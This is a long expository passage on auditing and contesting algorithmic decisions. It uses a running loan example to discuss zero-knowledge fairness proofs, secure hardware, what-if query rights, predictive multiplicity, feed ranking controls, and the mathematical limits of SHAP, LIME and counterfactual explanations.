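Here R combines the keys in the same way, as 30r₁ + 12r₂ + 2r₃. She needs only her own file to compute the left-hand side, and she doesn't learn any weight. The lender then sends her the numbers 4 and R. If g⁴ × hᴿ equals her result, the sealed weights give her 4 points.

Revealing totals, however, could let three applicants with sufficiently different files pool theirs and solve for the three weights. A full zero-knowledge proof would show only that an applicant's total does not exceed the threshold of 20.

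### Proofs for larger models and whole groups

A neural network also contains steps such as "replace negative numbers with zero", which adding and multiplying hidden weights can't reproduce. The software has to round the weights and break the entire calculation into additions and multiplications of whole numbers, and the operator commits to all the intermediate results. The software then encodes these results as polynomials so that two polynomials match only if every step is correct.

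Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. The checker therefore compares them at one random point, chosen from more than 10⁷⁵ possibilities. Even if the polynomials have a degree of one billion, a false calculation has less than a 1 in 10⁶⁶ chance of passing. Checking is fast, but the operator has to encode every step, so producing the proof takes far longer than running the model.

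Operators can use the same method to prove statements about many decisions. To prove a fairness bound, a lender commits to its model and a set of applications, runs the model on all of them within the proof, and counts the approvals in each group. If it approves 420 of 1,000 men and 390 of 1,000 women, the *demographic parity gap*, the difference between the two approval rates, is 3 percentage points. The lender can prove that the gap is below 5 points without revealing the model, the applicants or the exact figure. Kroll and colleagues mention that a lender could instead run each application a second time with the sex reversed and prove that the result stays the same.

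"Accountable Algorithms" works out a full design for the American diversity visa lottery, which awards up to 50,000 residence visas a year. Some applicants suspect the government of choosing favourites, and winners may face reprisals at home from people who believe they collaborated with the United States. Publishing the software wouldn't prove that the draw was fair, because it took its random numbers from the operating system and would pick different winners each time it ran. Publishing the applications as well would reveal the applicants' identities.

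In the redesign, the State Department commits to its software well before the draw and then to the applications. A public ceremony produces one random number, from which the software calculates all the others, so that anyone with the inputs can repeat the draw. The department then proves that running the committed software on the committed applications produced the announced winners. Officials could still invent applicants and give their places to people of their choice. Preventing this requires further methods from the design of voting systems.

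### What proofs cost

The first systems for proving fairness and explanations handled small models. FairProof (Yadav et al., 2024) gives each person a certificate of how far a small neural network treats similar people alike. ExpProof (2025) proves that an operator computed a LIME explanation correctly from its sealed model. The operator needs up to 1.5 minutes to generate the proof, and the affected person can check the 13-kilobyte proof in 0.12 seconds. This would address the Vienna court's concern about invented explanations, though it doesn't make LIME's explanations fit the model any better.

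ZKAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024), also covers training. The developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on those data produced those weights. It can then prove its answers to an auditor's questions, such as whether a certain image was in the data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrated this on image classifiers and simple recommendation models, which are much smaller than the one X uses. Franzese and colleagues (2025) reported that their fairness proofs, called OATH, were more than 1,300 times faster than earlier ones for neural networks and could handle models with tens of millions of parameters.

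For language models, researchers have mainly proved single runs. Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM (2024) could prove a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025, zkGPT proved a run of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, in under 25 seconds.

At 15 minutes each, proofs for 10,000 job applications would take one machine 104 days. An employer can reduce the work by committing to each decision at the time, which takes little computation, and producing proofs only for a sample that the auditor draws later. If the employer had used a different rule in 5% of cases, a random sample of 100 would have about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of missing all of them. A rejected applicant could also demand a proof for her own case.

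### What a proof leaves open

Suppose both missed payments on the loan applicant's record belong to somebody else. The lender can still produce a valid proof that she scored 4 points, because the proof covers the calculation, not the accuracy of the data. She would need to see the record to find the mistake.

A proof also can't show that the rule is just. A lender could commit to a formula that deducts points for being born in January and prove that it applied the formula to everyone. Someone has to decide which properties the law requires and define them precisely enough for software to test, but Kroll and colleagues note that laws are often vague on purpose. Even with a precise fairness bound, a lender could choose a set of applications on which its model happens to treat men and women alike, unless an auditor selects the applications or the proof covers all those received, as OATH's can.

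The operator may also use a different model from the one it sealed. American election officials have sometimes replaced certified voting software with newer, uncertified versions. A yearly fairness proof has the same weakness, because it doesn't link the audited model to everyday decisions. A proof sent with every refusal provides that link, as long as all applicants can check that their proofs refer to the same commitment. This requires more computation, and Godinot and colleagues point out that such cryptographic audits depend on the operator's active cooperation. Only a law or a large customer could make most operators cooperate.

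Secure hardware can establish which model ran with less computation than a cryptographic proof. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip then signs a statement that a model with a particular identifying code received this input and returned that output, and anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. The model runs at almost normal speed, so this is practical even for large language models.

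The checker has to trust the manufacturer and the chip instead of the mathematics. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract the signing keys from current Intel and AMD systems, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The operator being audited often owns the server and is therefore best placed to carry out such an attack.

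## The case for rights to test, correct and control decisions

If the loan applicant's file contains somebody else's missed payments, neither a truthful explanation nor a valid proof will get her the loan. Some researchers conclude that people need evidence and controls more than explanations. They want the applicant to be able to check her file and try the lender's system with different inputs, and the lender to reverse its refusal if she shows it was wrong.

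Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out what she would have to show.

### Two standards for a correct decision

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision *normatively correct* if it matches that fact, so refusing someone who would have repaid is normatively incorrect. Nobody knows the fact in advance, so the bank works with probabilities and accepts some risk. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it follows from the true probability, given the person's features, and the bank's threshold τ:

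approve if P(repays | features) > τ

Suppose 31% of people with the loan applicant's income, debts and missed payments would repay. If the bank requires a 50% chance of repayment, refusing her is epistemically correct, even if she is one of the 31%. The bank's actual decision can depart from this standard because its model only estimates the probability and her file may contain mistakes.

Both standards take the bank's aims as given. Most disputes end in negotiation rather than court, and a bank that says it lends to people likely to repay can hardly defend a refusal that breaks its own rule. An applicant who thinks the threshold is too strict or the model is discriminatory needs a different argument, because a discriminatory decision can still be epistemically correct.

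### Why explanations find errors in the wrong place

Many researchers hoped that explanations and common sense together would expose bad decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from a German credit dataset. Their model refused someone who had asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved a request for 1,382. (The model was a deliberately overgrown decision tree. It was right in 68% of test cases, and approving everyone would have been right in about 70%.)

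If two such similar requests deserve the same answer, one of the two decisions must be a mistake. That mistake may be the approval of the larger loan, in which case the bank should refuse both.

A small artificial case shows that this can happen with other explanation methods too. Suppose the only feature, x, lies between 0 and 1 and equals the true probability of repaying. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank should approve everyone whose x is above 0.5. Its model estimates the probability as 2x when x is at most 0.5 and as 2 − 2x when x is higher, so it approves people whose x is between 0.25 and 0.75.

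| Person | Explanation | Correct intuition it conflicts with | Where the error is | Decision about this person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.2, refused | Counterfactual: at 0.26 you would have been approved | Similar people deserve the same answer | The approval at 0.26 | Correct |
| x = 0.6, approved | LIME: a higher x lowers the estimate | A higher x should help | The estimate, 0.8 instead of 0.6 | Correct |
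| x = 0.55, approved | Anchors: everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 is approved | An x below 0.5 is reason enough to refuse | Approvals just below 0.5 | Correct |

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the intuition is correct, such a conflict guarantees that the model makes an error within a small distance of the person. For counterfactuals and Anchors, the error is a wrong decision about somebody, although for Anchors the guarantee holds only if the rule and the intuition overlap enough. For LIME, the error may be only a wrong estimate that changes nobody's decision, and even that is guaranteed only if LIME's straight line fits the model closely. Since most models make errors somewhere, a bank can accept the finding and stand by its refusal.

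The result for Anchors is weaker than it looks because the rule about people below 0.5 doesn't cover the person at 0.55. If a correct rule of this kind did cover an applicant, and the model did the opposite, the decision about her would be wrong. But such rules are hard to find in practice. For example, a high salary may seem reason enough to approve a loan until one learns about the applicant's debts.

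### When equally good models disagree

The first kind of evidence that can justify a reversal is *predictive multiplicity*, where equally accurate models produce different decisions for the same person. Suppose another formula predicts past loans as well as the lender's, but deducts only 0.1 for each thousand euros of debt and 0.3 for each missed payment. The loan applicant's score would be −1 + 3 − 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is enough for approval, so the lender would need a reason for using its own formula.

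Now suppose the lender trains 100 equally good models, and 30 of them approve her. If approval is the epistemically correct decision, the other 70 are wrong. If refusal is correct, the 30 are wrong. Either way,

P(decision is wrong) ≥ min(share approving, share refusing) = min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.3

The estimated chance of a wrong decision is therefore at least 30%. This assumes that her features are recorded correctly, that the lender's model is a random draw from the same selection process as the other models, and that nothing favours the lender's model over the others. Small samples tend to make the bound too low. If good models are evenly split, a sample of two gives a bound of 0% half the time and 50% the other half, which averages 25% instead of 50%.

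The 30% is the chance that a randomly drawn model gets her case wrong, before anyone knows what that model decided. It no longer applies once the lender has refused her, because the lender's model is then known to be among the 70% that refuse her, and those are either all right or all wrong about her. A majority vote would refuse her too. So a 30–70 split is a good reason to review the case but a weak reason to reverse the decision outright.

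The same split can arise when all the models put her chance of repaying close to the threshold, say between 48% and 52%, or when their estimates range from 10% to 90%. Every threshold produces borderline cases like the first. A wide range suggests that the data on past loans contain little information about people like her, which gives the lender more reason to look for further information. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that predictions vary most near decision boundaries and that this disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

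The answer also depends on which models count as equally good. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses an error tolerance, as Semenova and colleagues did. A looser tolerance admits more models, which may disagree. Freiesleben and colleagues instead require that the models come from the same selection process. They also want the sample of models to be random and independent of the applicant's file. Otherwise the applicant and the lender could each search for models that support the decision they want.

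*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) says that finding all the good models is generally infeasible, except for simple types such as small decision trees and rule sets. It also describes a simpler measure of arbitrariness, the chance that two randomly drawn models agree about a person. If 30% of the models predict one outcome for a person and 70% predict the other, this chance is 0.3² + 0.7² = 58%, not much above the minimum of 50%.

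### Wrong data and missing evidence

Correcting the data gives the loan applicant a stronger case. If both missed payments belong to somebody else, her score becomes 0.2 and she qualifies under the same formula. Freiesleben and colleagues show that, if the model is correct, proving the true values is enough to establish that the refusal was wrong. The lender could dispute this only by questioning the model it uses for everyone else.

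But she has to know which corrections matter. *What-if access* would let her enter a limited number of altered files and see the results. Proving that just one of the missed payments isn't hers won't get her the loan. Suppose the credit bureau also counted a debt of 2,500 euros twice. Correcting only the debt gives −0.425, but correcting both mistakes gives 0.075. With what-if access, she could find this out before collecting any documents.

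The model may also leave out a fact that would change the decision, which Freiesleben and colleagues call *overruling evidence*. The loan formula, for instance, ignores guarantors. Of 100 people with the same file as the applicant, 31 would repay. Suppose 20 of the 100 have a guarantor, and 15 of those 20 would repay, compared with 16 of the other 80. Refusing all 100 leads to 31 wrong decisions. Approving only the 20 with a guarantor leads to 21, made up of 5 defaults and 16 people wrongly refused.

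Freiesleben and colleagues present a general theorem that extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the probabilities are exact. This holds at a threshold of 50% but can fail at others. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment and approves 100 people, of whom 85 will repay, so it makes 15 mistakes. New evidence then divides them into 50 people with a 78% chance and 50 with a 92% chance. The lender now refuses the first group, including 39 who would have repaid, and lends to 4 in the second group who won't repay, which makes 43 mistakes. But a threshold of 80% implies that a default costs the lender four times as much as a wrongful refusal. If each wrongful refusal counts as 1, the lender's total cost falls from 60 to 55. Extra evidence therefore serves the lender's aims, but it doesn't necessarily reduce wrongful refusals.

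In practice, the lender has no model that includes the guarantor, so the applicant has to persuade an employee that the guarantee makes enough difference. Freiesleben and colleagues think lenders should be most open to such arguments when the model is inaccurate or the case is uncertain.

They also argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to all this evidence. The right to express a point of view fits overruling evidence well. The right to "meaningful information" less clearly covers what-if access and a count of disagreeing models, and lenders would object to the cost of training many models. Credit applicants have a clearer legal basis for correcting data. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate financial information. Górski also argues that this directive,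 rather than Article 86 of the AI Act, governs explanations of credit decisions, because Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the right.

### A right to query the system

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes to turn what-if access into a legal right. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could request access to a test version of the model that made it and submit up to 50 altered files. The operator would return scores and percentiles without revealing the model's internals. The person could therefore test the factor she suspects, whereas in an ordinary counterfactual explanation the operator chooses which change to report.

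Regulators would list changes that should make no difference, such as how a name is formatted or which of two equivalent terms an applicant uses. Any of four results would then give grounds for an appeal:

| Result of the test | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision flips | A hiring score rises from 0.42 to 0.71, and the pass mark is 0.60 |
| The person moves by more than 15 percentile points | From the 23rd percentile to the 41st |
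| Someone within 10 percentile points of the threshold moves by more than 5 | From the 56th percentile to the 48th, with a threshold at the 60th |
| At least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination | Several terms associated with age each lower the score |

In Stewart's main example, Maria, aged 58, scores 0.42. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would have to justify the difference, but it would not automatically have to hire or even interview her. The loan applicant could not appeal merely because she would have been approved with lower debts, since debts are a legitimate consideration.

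Much therefore depends on which changes count as irrelevant, and no list can cover every case. "25 years of experience" and "extensive experience" may mean the same thing for one job but not for another. Stewart leaves such questions to whoever hears the appeal. The limit of 50 queries is meant to stop people from copying the model.

Many people wouldn't know what to test. Stewart suggests that operators run a standard set of 10 to 15 tests on request and report the results in plain language, and that publicly funded testers handle harder cases.

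Stewart supports the proposal with an analysis of 168 legal disputes. Among resolved cases, claimants who had obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without it in 1 of 11. The quality of the explanation they had received made almost no difference. Stewart acknowledges that these results don't show that access caused the wins, because lawyers tend to pursue claims they can prove. Stewart was also the only coder, and in borderline cases recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims, and no access if their claims stayed general. This made strong cases more likely to count as cases with access. Some totals also differ between the tables.

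### What a counterfactual can add to a challenge

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard than Freiesleben and colleagues because they ask what would justify reviewing a decision rather than reversing it. A serious possibility of error is enough to justify a review.

By this standard, "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" is powerful evidence of discrimination, even if a smaller change, such as an extra year of experience, would also have led to an interview. An operator that reports only the nearest counterfactual could therefore conceal discrimination without saying anything false.

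Finding the right counterfactual may take many attempts. A model that rejects a Black woman might also reject an otherwise identical white woman or Black man, but accept an otherwise identical white man. With three characteristics that have two values each, there are seven alternatives to the person's own combination, and with five there are 31.

Counterfactuals can also show that a general pattern doesn't fit a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a man because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, but he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan, you would not have been at high risk" shows him which assumption to challenge. He can use it only if he or an adviser knows the medical background.

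Counterfactuals are a poor tool for finding mistakes in the data. The loan applicant might learn, correctly, that an income above 38 would have been enough, but she would learn nothing about the missed payments. Showing her the file would be simpler and more reliable. Huang and Grote recommend letting people choose several queries themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. They accept that this would remove much of the cost advantage that made counterfactuals attractive.

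### Why explanations still matter

The contrast between explaining and contesting decisions can be overstated, because an explanation can help someone contest a decision. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation, some of whom had helped prepare the AI Act. Many saw explaining and contesting as serving the same end, giving people control over decisions that matter to them. "Contesting presupposes understanding," one said. If the loan applicant's letter names missed payments, she knows which entries to check first, which matters because she can make only a limited number of queries.

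The experts also distinguished explaining how a system works from justifying its decisions. Górski makes a similar distinction for credit decisions and argues that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification. If a lender says that being 55 contributed 40% towards a refusal, the applicant knows how much her age counted but not whether the lender was allowed to consider it.

Testing and correcting individual decisions also has limits. Schmude and colleagues asked the experts about a French system that scores 13 million households for possible welfare fraud and flags 100,000 a year for investigation. Someone in a flagged household may find that the agency followed all its rules. If the policy itself is bad, a group of claimants or a civil society organisation is better placed to challenge it.

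Pamuk warns in *Beyond Transparency* that counterfactuals can increase the state's power over people. A child-protection system might tell parents that they could keep their child if they moved house or had mental health treatment. The parents would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them. What-if access would let them question the advice, but the agency would still choose the goal and the threshold. Pamuk therefore wants governments to justify whole systems publicly, by standards set through politics.

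Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* calls on gig platforms to keep a public register of the algorithms that manage workers, showing how important each input is, and to offer human review. Workers could use the register in collective bargaining, which would help them even if no individual decision was mistaken.

### How controls change a feed

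Stewart would not extend individual query rights to recommendations, because their effects are usually smaller and easier to reverse. But platforms can give users settings that change how their feeds are ranked, because a feed is supposed to suit the person reading it. A lender couldn't let applicants choose the weight on missed payments, since they would choose zero.

The software behind a feed usually collects a pool of candidate posts and then ranks them. As in X's published code, it scores each post by multiplying each predicted reaction by a weight and adding the results. A control can change the pool, add to the score or replace the formula. The table shows a simple way to build each type of control.

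| Control | How it can enter the ranking |
|---|---|
| "See less" button | The platform predicts which other posts the user would reject, and subtracts points from them |
| Muted keyword | The software removes matching posts before scoring |
| Topic or format setting | Matching posts gain or lose a fixed number of points |
| Request in plain language | Posts gain points according to how well they fit the request |
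| Chosen or third-party feed | A different formula ranks the posts, often from a different pool |

Suppose a political post scores 0.033 and a recipe 0.020. If "less politics" subtracts 0.02, the political post drops to 0.013 and appears below the recipe. It can still reach the top of the feed if everything else scores lower. Muting the word "election" would remove any post that matches.

In October, Substack announced several such settings, including options to see more or less video, mute keywords and prioritize long articles (*You told us you wanted more control over your feed*, 2026). Meta's Your Algorithm feature lets users opt in or out of topics (Hutchinson, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, 2026). Facebook users can also add or remove interests by writing to a chatbot (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, October). These instructions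 apply to both the main feed and short videos (MediaPost, *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization*, 2026).

Users can adjust only what the company has chosen to make adjustable. Instagram extended its personalisation controls to the main feed in June, but Bell (2026) pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that these controls don't let people ask for more posts from the accounts they follow.

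Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, show in detail how a request in plain language can become part of the score:

score = Σ weight × predicted reaction + w × fit(user, post, request)

Suppose a user asks for long history videos. An angry political post has a base score of 0.033 and a fit of 0.1, and a history video has a base score of 0.020 and a fit of 0.9. Each item's total is its base score plus w times its fit. With w = 0.01, the totals are 0.034 and 0.029, so the political post ranks first. With w = 0.02, they are 0.035 and 0.038, so the history video ranks first. Whoever sets w decides how much the request counts relative to the user's past behaviour. Carroll and colleagues note that a platform could let users set w themselves.

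Asking a language model to judge billions of posts for every request would be too slow. Carroll and colleagues instead had one judge 220,000 simulated examples about films, then trained two networks to imitate its judgments. One network turns the request into a vector, the other turns each film into a vector, and multiplying the two estimates how well the film fits the request. The software can compute the film vectors in advance, so a new request needs only one network run. This makes it practical to use the request when collecting the pool of candidates as well as when ranking them, which matters because ranking cannot add a history video to the feed if the pool contains none.

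A plain-language request can also produce rules that the user can read. *PILOT* (2025) describes a system that proposes rules based on the request and adds them only after the user accepts them. The system then filters and ranks posts by a fixed procedure. It requires a closer match to exclude a post than to include one, because users can see an unwanted post but won't notice a missing one.

Third-party feeds give users the widest choice. The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build and share feeds. Tools such as Skyfeed and Graze let people rank posts by topic, keyword, author or emotional tone, according to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026). *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) also proposes letting users choose among audited ranking algorithms, change their settings and compare the resulting feeds side by side.

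All of these controls are for readers. If the platform wrongly labels an author's posts as spam, she can't fix that by adjusting her own feed.

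## Do explanations give the reasons that produced the decision?

Someone who receives only a letter from a lender has to trust that the reasons in it are the ones that mattered, because she can't test the lender's system with altered files to see what changes the decision. Rudin argued in 2018 that explanations of unreadable models must be wrong somewhere. Researchers have since used proofs and experiments to find out when such explanations are wrong and how badly.

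A decision may have no single reason, even when the whole calculation is public. Amgoud and Cooper define one strict kind of reason, a part of someone's file for which any other values would change the decision, and prove that no method can find such a part in every case. The loan refusal has no such part. The applicant would still score below 0 with one missed payment instead of two, with an income of 31, or with debts of 11. Her income, debts and missed payments produced the score together, and the formula alone doesn't rank them.

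### How the comparison group picks the reason

The main reason can change even when the applicant is compared with one average instead of another. When SHAP compared her with the average of all applicants, her main problem was income. Suppose the lender instead compares her with the average customer of her own branch, where average debts and missed payments are the same but average income is 32 instead of 40.

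| Comparison group | Baseline score | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (40, 8, 0.5) | 1.55 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.75 |
| Her branch (32, 8, 0.5) | 0.75 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.75 |

Missed payments are now the main reason, and income has fallen from first to last. A letter that gives "income too low" as the reason is incomplete unless it also names the group in which her income is low.

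Curved models have the same problem. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) explains that in any additive model, SHAP takes the value of a feature's curve for this applicant and subtracts the curve's average in the comparison group. The result therefore depends on which group is used.

Lenders can also compare the applicant with people they approved. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a method that compares her with several approved files one at a time and takes a weighted average of the results. Suppose there are two such files, the first with an income of 38, debts of 10 and two missed payments, and the second with an income of 30, debts of 10 and no missed payments. She loses 0.8 on income and 0.3 on debt against the first file, and 0.3 on debt and 1.0 on missed payments against the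 second.

If both files count equally, missed payments have the largest share at 0.5, ahead of income at 0.4. If the first file counts for 70%, income has the largest share at 0.56 and missed payments fall to 0.3. Either way, the shares add up exactly to the average gap in scores. The paper warns that this exactness doesn't show that the lender chose suitable files. It also doesn't show which fact to name when the lender has grouped several together. A large share for "revolving credit", for instance, could mean that the balance was too high or the credit limit too low.

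### One attribution, two opposite models

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that, for flexible models, using a feature's attribution to infer how changing that feature would affect the decision can be no better than guessing. Yet people tend to read attributions as advice and conclude, for example, that earning more would help if income has a large negative share.

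For example, two models might use income as their only feature and both give a score of −0.8 to an applicant who earns €30,000. Near that income, the first model's score rises by 0.1 for each extra thousand euros, while the second's falls by 0.1. Further away, the two curves bend so that both models have an average score of 0.2. With a single feature, SHAP attributes the whole difference between the applicant's score and the average to income, which gives −1.0 for both models. The applicant can't tell from this number whether earning more would raise or lower her score.

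The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The shares must add up to the gap between the person's score and the baseline, and in a model without interactions, each feature's share must depend only on that feature's own curve. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes on the way from a baseline to the person's file. Suppose the applicant has some rule for deciding from the shares whether the score rises or falls near her. Let p be the chance that the rule is right about a rising model, and q the chance that it is right about a falling one, in each case for the model that suits the rule least. Then

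p + q ≤ 1

and she could do as well by tossing a coin. To prove this, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the applicant and any share, the family of models contains one that has both. The family must be flexible enough to bend freely away from her. Neural networks of reasonable size are that flexible. Linear models like the loan formula are not, and attributions describe them correctly.

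A worst case may never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets, and trained ten neural networks on each. For 20 randomly chosen cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by up to 10% of its range and recorded which direction gave the higher output. They checked whether the attributions predicted that direction. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Methods that use only the immediate neighbourhood of a case, such as LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

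SHAP compares a person with an average that may be very different from them, so a test of small changes puts it at a disadvantage. But the test fits what refused applicants want to learn from an explanation, which is how a change would affect the decision.

Günther and colleagues require even less of an explanation. They call it *informative* if it rules out at least some of the ways the model might treat other people. An explanation that only repeated the score, for example, would be perfectly faithful but would rule out nothing. They prove that SHAP values are uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. Ordinary counterfactuals are uninformative for such trees and for smooth functions in general. In these cases, the recipient can't exclude any pattern of decisions about any finite group of other people, however many explanations she collects.

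The result extends to some models that Rudin would accept, namely additive models whose curves can have any number of steps. If a lender uses such a model and shows applicants only their SHAP values and not the curves, the applicants can't conclude anything certain about other files, although they could work out every decision if they had the curves.

One exception is a counterfactual that is provably the nearest approved file, because every file closer to the applicant's own must then be a refusal. The search methods used in practice don't guarantee that they find the nearest one. The standard is also strict in counting only what the recipient can exclude with certainty. An explanation could still make some behaviour much more likely, a possibility Günther and colleagues leave to future research.

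### When methods disagree

Data scientists ran into these problems long before the proofs. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 of them at American technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 of them used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had received two explanations of the same loan refusal, one counting a past bankruptcy against the applicant and the other counting it in her favour. In a separate survey, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants either chose by an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

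Measured comparisons also show large disagreements between explanation methods. Sarpong and Commey report that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets, the typical correlation between two methods' rankings was below 0.5. In a credit-risk experiment in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME had eight of their ten most important features in common but ranked them differently. The rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and with so few features this could easily be chance. LIME's most important feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

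Defenders reply that these methods measure different things. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) attributes most of the disagreement to how each method measures an effect, and very little to the quality of the explanations. Sarpong and Commey also expect two methods with different baselines to differ, and think a conflict points to a fault only if the baseline and other settings are the same. This is a good defence of the calculations, but it doesn't help the applicant, whose letter contains one ranking and no settings.

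Another result is harder to explain in this way, because only the type of model changes, not the method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models on 24 datasets. Both SHAP and LIME gave tree-based and linear models systematically different attributions, even when the models' predictions were identical.

One likely cause is that SHAP fills in features with other people's values, which can create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Two models that give the same output for every real applicant may give different outputs for these artificial ones. Günther and colleagues prove that in an extreme case, where two features always have the same value in real data, SHAP values contain no information about how the model treats real people.

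All these problems arise even if the lender is honest, and a provider that isn't can make its model's explanations look innocent.

### Reasons that change when the lender retrains

Equally accurate models can differ in the features they rely on as well as in their decisions. Retraining on the same data is enough to cause this, because training usually involves some randomness. It happens most easily with features that carry nearly the same information, such as salary and bonus.

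Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

- It is *faithful*: whenever a model relies more on one feature than on another, the ranking puts that feature first.
- It is *stable*: the ranking is the same for every retrained version of the model.
- It is *complete*: for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other.

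To prove this, take two versions of the model, one that relies more on salary and one that relies more on bonus. A complete ranking has to put one of these features first, say salary. A stable ranking must then put salary first for the second version too. But that version relies more on bonus, so the ranking isn't faithful to it. If the ranking puts bonus first instead, it isn't faithful to the first version.

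The proof assumes that retraining can reverse the order. Caraker and colleagues argue that this is practically unavoidable when two features are correlated and equally useful, and they tested how often it happens. They simulated 10,000 loan applications with five related kinds of income (salary, bonus, overtime, commission and equity) and three unrelated features, and trained 25 models on them. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on the model. The most common swap was between salary and bonus.

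In real data on 32,581 loans from the company Lending Club, by contrast, several features were correlated but no pair changed places. A borrower's age and length of credit history were correlated, but age contributed about three times as much, so their order stayed the same. The simulation therefore shows what can happen when a lender records many near-duplicates of one fact. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair that changed places in more than 10% of retrained models.

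A lender can avoid many of these swaps by giving up completeness and reporting salary and bonus together as "income", as banks often do. Caraker and colleagues instead propose averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the features are indistinguishable. In their simulation, this gave every refused applicant a stable main reason. But the average describes all of these models, and the lender used only one of them to refuse the applicant. The average is an improvement for a researcher who wants to know what predicts default. An applicant who asks why this lender refused her needs an explanation of the model it used, even if another random seed would have led to a different one.

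### Advice that expires

Retraining is a bigger problem for recourse, because people need time to act on advice. Suppose the loan applicant learns that she would have been approved with debts below 6,670 euros. She spends a year reducing them to 6,500, which would give her a score of 0.025 under the old formula. Meanwhile, the lender has retrained its model on newer loans, and each missed payment now lowers the score by 0.55 points instead of 0.5. Her score is −0.075, so the lender refuses her again even though she followed its advice.

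Counterfactual searches make this likely because they look for the smallest change that works, which usually leaves the person just past the threshold. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, instead search for a change that would still work if the model shifted somewhat. Their method finds the model least favourable to the applicant within a set of slightly altered models, then looks for a manageable change that would still meet that model's threshold. If the lender expects the penalty for a missed payment to stay between 0.45 and 0.55, the applicant needs debts below 6,000 euros. She has to repay 670 euros more, and the guarantee still fails if the penalty rises to 0.6.

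A lender could also promise to honour its advice for a year, even if the model changes. That would move the risk from the applicant to the lender, which decides when to retrain.

### What a lender would have to disclose

If an explanation is uninformative because the model might do anything on other inputs, the lender can make it more informative by disclosing what the model does on them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching this information to each explanation.

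They give the example of a 32-year-old with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, whose bank advises her to increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year, so she will be 34 when she reapplies, and she assumes that advice for a 32-year-old will still apply. She also assumes that $15,000 would be at least as good as $14,000. Both assumptions could be false if the bank's model is complicated, and she has no way of knowing.

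An *explanation card* lists the conditions under which the advice holds. For an applicant refused by a decision tree trained on German credit data, the advice is to open a savings account with at least 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this works only if he doesn't open a checking account. His housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or more dependants might change the result. The card also describes which similar applicants would get the same decision and advice. For the woman in the loan example, a card could read: "With debts of 6,000 euros you would be approved, as long as your income stays above 29,000 euros and you have no more than two missed payments."

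Unlike an ordinary counterfactual, which describes a single file, a card describes a region. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual becomes informative once the lender specifies a region around it, or around the applicant's present file, in which the advice holds. The region may be tiny, but the applicant at least learns this from the card. The card applies only to the present model, so in the loan example it would also need an expiry date.

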